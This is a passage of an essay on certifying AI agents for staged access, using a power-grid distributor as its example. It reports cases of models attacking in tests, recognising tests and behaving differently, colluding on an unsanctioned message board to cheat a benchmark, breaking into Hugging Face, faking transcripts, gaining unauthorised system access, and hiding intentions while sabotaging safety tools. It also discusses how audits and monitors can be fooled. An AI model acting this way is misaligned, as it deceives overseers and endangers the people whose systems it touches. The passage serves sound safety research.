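| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
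| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 has the same perfect score as Opus 5.5, but it held back mainly because it had met or expected practical obstacles. This is much less reassuring, because promotion to a higher access tier removes obstacles. A certifier should therefore record why an agent didn't misbehave, as far as its reasoning shows.

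The later Anthropic models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also recognised the test far more often. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its conduct in only 2% of runs, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the improvement.

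Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs. By the rule of three, this would put its true rate below about 1% if the runs were independent. But if it had recognised the test in 90% of the runs and always behaved well when it did, only the other 30 would be informative, and the upper limit would rise to about 10%.

GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, yet it attempted the attack in 32%. A test in a simulated environment, such as a power grid, could make a model look safer than it is if the model holds back because it thinks it is being judged. It could also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model that thinks nothing around it is real may see no harm in going ahead. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found models mistaking real work for a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic. They recommend treating bad conduct as important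 evidence even if the model says that its surroundings are simulated.

### Agents that wanted to know how they were scored

The same month, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, used an unsanctioned message board. They had a general way to cheat on the benchmark within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept it.

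About 700 of the agents took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The investigators concluded that the main motive was to learn how the scoring software worked. Unlike in a treacherous turn, the agents acted at the first opportunity instead of waiting for more access. But agents that study how they are scored so persistently could learn to pass a gate without becoming safer.

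Seven per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were fake. A distributor that promotes its agent to a higher access tier based on the agent's own logs could therefore be relying on invented work. The grid controller should keep a separate record that the agent can't alter.

The investigation was brief, and OpenAI could redact the published report. In a statement reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. Their account of the motive also depends partly on what the agents wrote about themselves.

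### Unauthorised access to real systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic found that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards treating its targets as simulated. This suggests that the model was persisting with its task more than following a concealed plan. Even so, an agent that mistakes a live substation for a simulated one is dangerous to an electricity distributor, whatever its motive.

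Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts but missed the fourth, which came to light in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Four cases in 481 million transcripts don't give a useful failure rate, because in most of those transcripts the model probably had no opportunity to do similar harm. The scan also relied on Claude to review 9.2 million suspicious transcripts. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's routine monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's faulty reasoning made it look acceptable.

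### Is it error or strategy?

Supporters of staged access can point out that most known failures look like bad judgment in pursuit of a task. Anthropic did not believe Mythos Preview had dangerous coherent goals, though it had seen the model misbehave to complete a task. Its routine monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*. There is good evidence that errors are more common than strategic behavior among known failures, but this tells us much less about systems that wait for a chance to misbehave, because a system that did so undetected would not appear among those failures.

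It can also be hard to tell whether a model is making a mistake or acting strategically. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the maintainer was real, they found 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence of simulation, although many real programmers use them. If the mistakes were random, some should have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they did not know enough about the training to confirm this.

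*Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* argues that beliefs like these should count as alignment failures, not honest mistakes. The distinction matters in practice because better information should correct an honest mistake, but Mythos 5 had the information and attacked anyway.

AI systems can develop hidden aims that nobody intended, at least in the laboratory. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic experiment from November 2025 with a model trained on real coding tasks. The model learned to cheat on them, then began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do either. This supports the first half of Bostrom's argument, that a system may conceal its aims. It doesn't show a system behaving well for months to win promotion, and there is no well-documented case of that in real use.

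Developers acknowledge uncertainty in their own risk estimates. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judges unknown severe misalignment across all situations "very unlikely", but lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the overall risk from misalignment from very low to low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that the risk was still low for Mythos 5.2.

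Staged exposure does catch careless and impatient systems, provided someone notices what they do. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in about 21% of its runs in UK AISI's original test. If runs are independent, a system with that rate has less than a 1% chance of getting through 20 similar runs cleanly. *Incident Report* says that AISI's security team discovered the activity through unusual data transfers, so a certifier that looked only at final scores might have missed it.

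### Tests that a system cannot recognise

Karnofsky suggests random audits as one remedy. A distributor could run them after promotion by sending some of an agent's commands to a simulator without any visible sign. Suppose that nine in ten apparent chances to do serious harm are fake and the system can't tell which. If every dangerous system waits for promotion and then acts at the first chance, nine in ten will expose themselves harmlessly, and the expected loss falls from 10 to 1.

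The result depends heavily on how well the fake opportunities are disguised. The loss is 1.8 if the system recognises and ignores half of them, and 5.3 if it recognises and ignores nine in ten, by which point most of the benefit has gone. Disguising a test well is difficult. UK AISI put an AI agent in a sealed test environment and tried to hide where it was, but the agent still identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. A grid simulator would have to reproduce the delays, faulty sensors and badly written notes of a real control room. Replaying past evenings from the company's own records would probably be more convincing than inventing new ones.

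Researchers can also look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. They find a pattern of internal activity that appears when the model treats a situation as a test, suppress it and run the test again. If the model then behaves worse, its good conduct depended partly on recognising the test. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview includes work of this kind. The method can mislead if the researchers suppress only part of the recognition, or disturb something else the model needs. It also requires access to the model's internals. An ordinary distributor doesn't have that access, and a certifier would have to negotiate for it.

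Reading a model's written reasoning is easier, and AISI needed that reasoning to analyse its incident, but it may not reveal the real cause of an action. The case for realistic tests and internal methods rests on early results and plausible arguments. Nobody has yet shown that a certifier could use these techniques to catch a system that was waiting to be promoted before misbehaving.

### Experiments that could settle the dispute

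Researchers could test AISI's and Anthropic's competing explanations for the improvement in newer models by rerunning the 100 scenarios on Opus 5.5 with its recognition of tests suppressed. If it still almost never attacked, better training would be the likelier explanation. A rise to 10% would mean about 30 attacks in 300 runs, up from none, which is far too many to attribute to chance. The researchers would also need to suppress an unrelated pattern in a comparison group, to check that the intervention itself wasn't causing the attacks.

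Researchers could test whether gates catch systems that wait to misbehave. They would train some models to behave well until they receive switching commands on a simulated grid, mix them with ordinary models, and ask certifiers to find them. If certifiers missed a quarter of them, and real waiting systems were equally hard to find, the expected loss in the example would be 2.5 instead of 10. The true miss rate could be higher, because models trained to wait may be easier to detect than models that developed hidden aims during ordinary training.

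Investigators also need to study agents' motives after real incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log agents' misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst cases, ideally with independent researchers, to find the motives and how they arose in training. For a grid agent, investigators could check whether its behaviour changed suddenly soon after promotion. A gradual rise in mistakes would suggest that the new work was harder. If the agent had handled the same decisions well in simulation but committed its first serious violation within hours of gaining access to switching commands, that would be much better evidence that it had been waiting for the chance.
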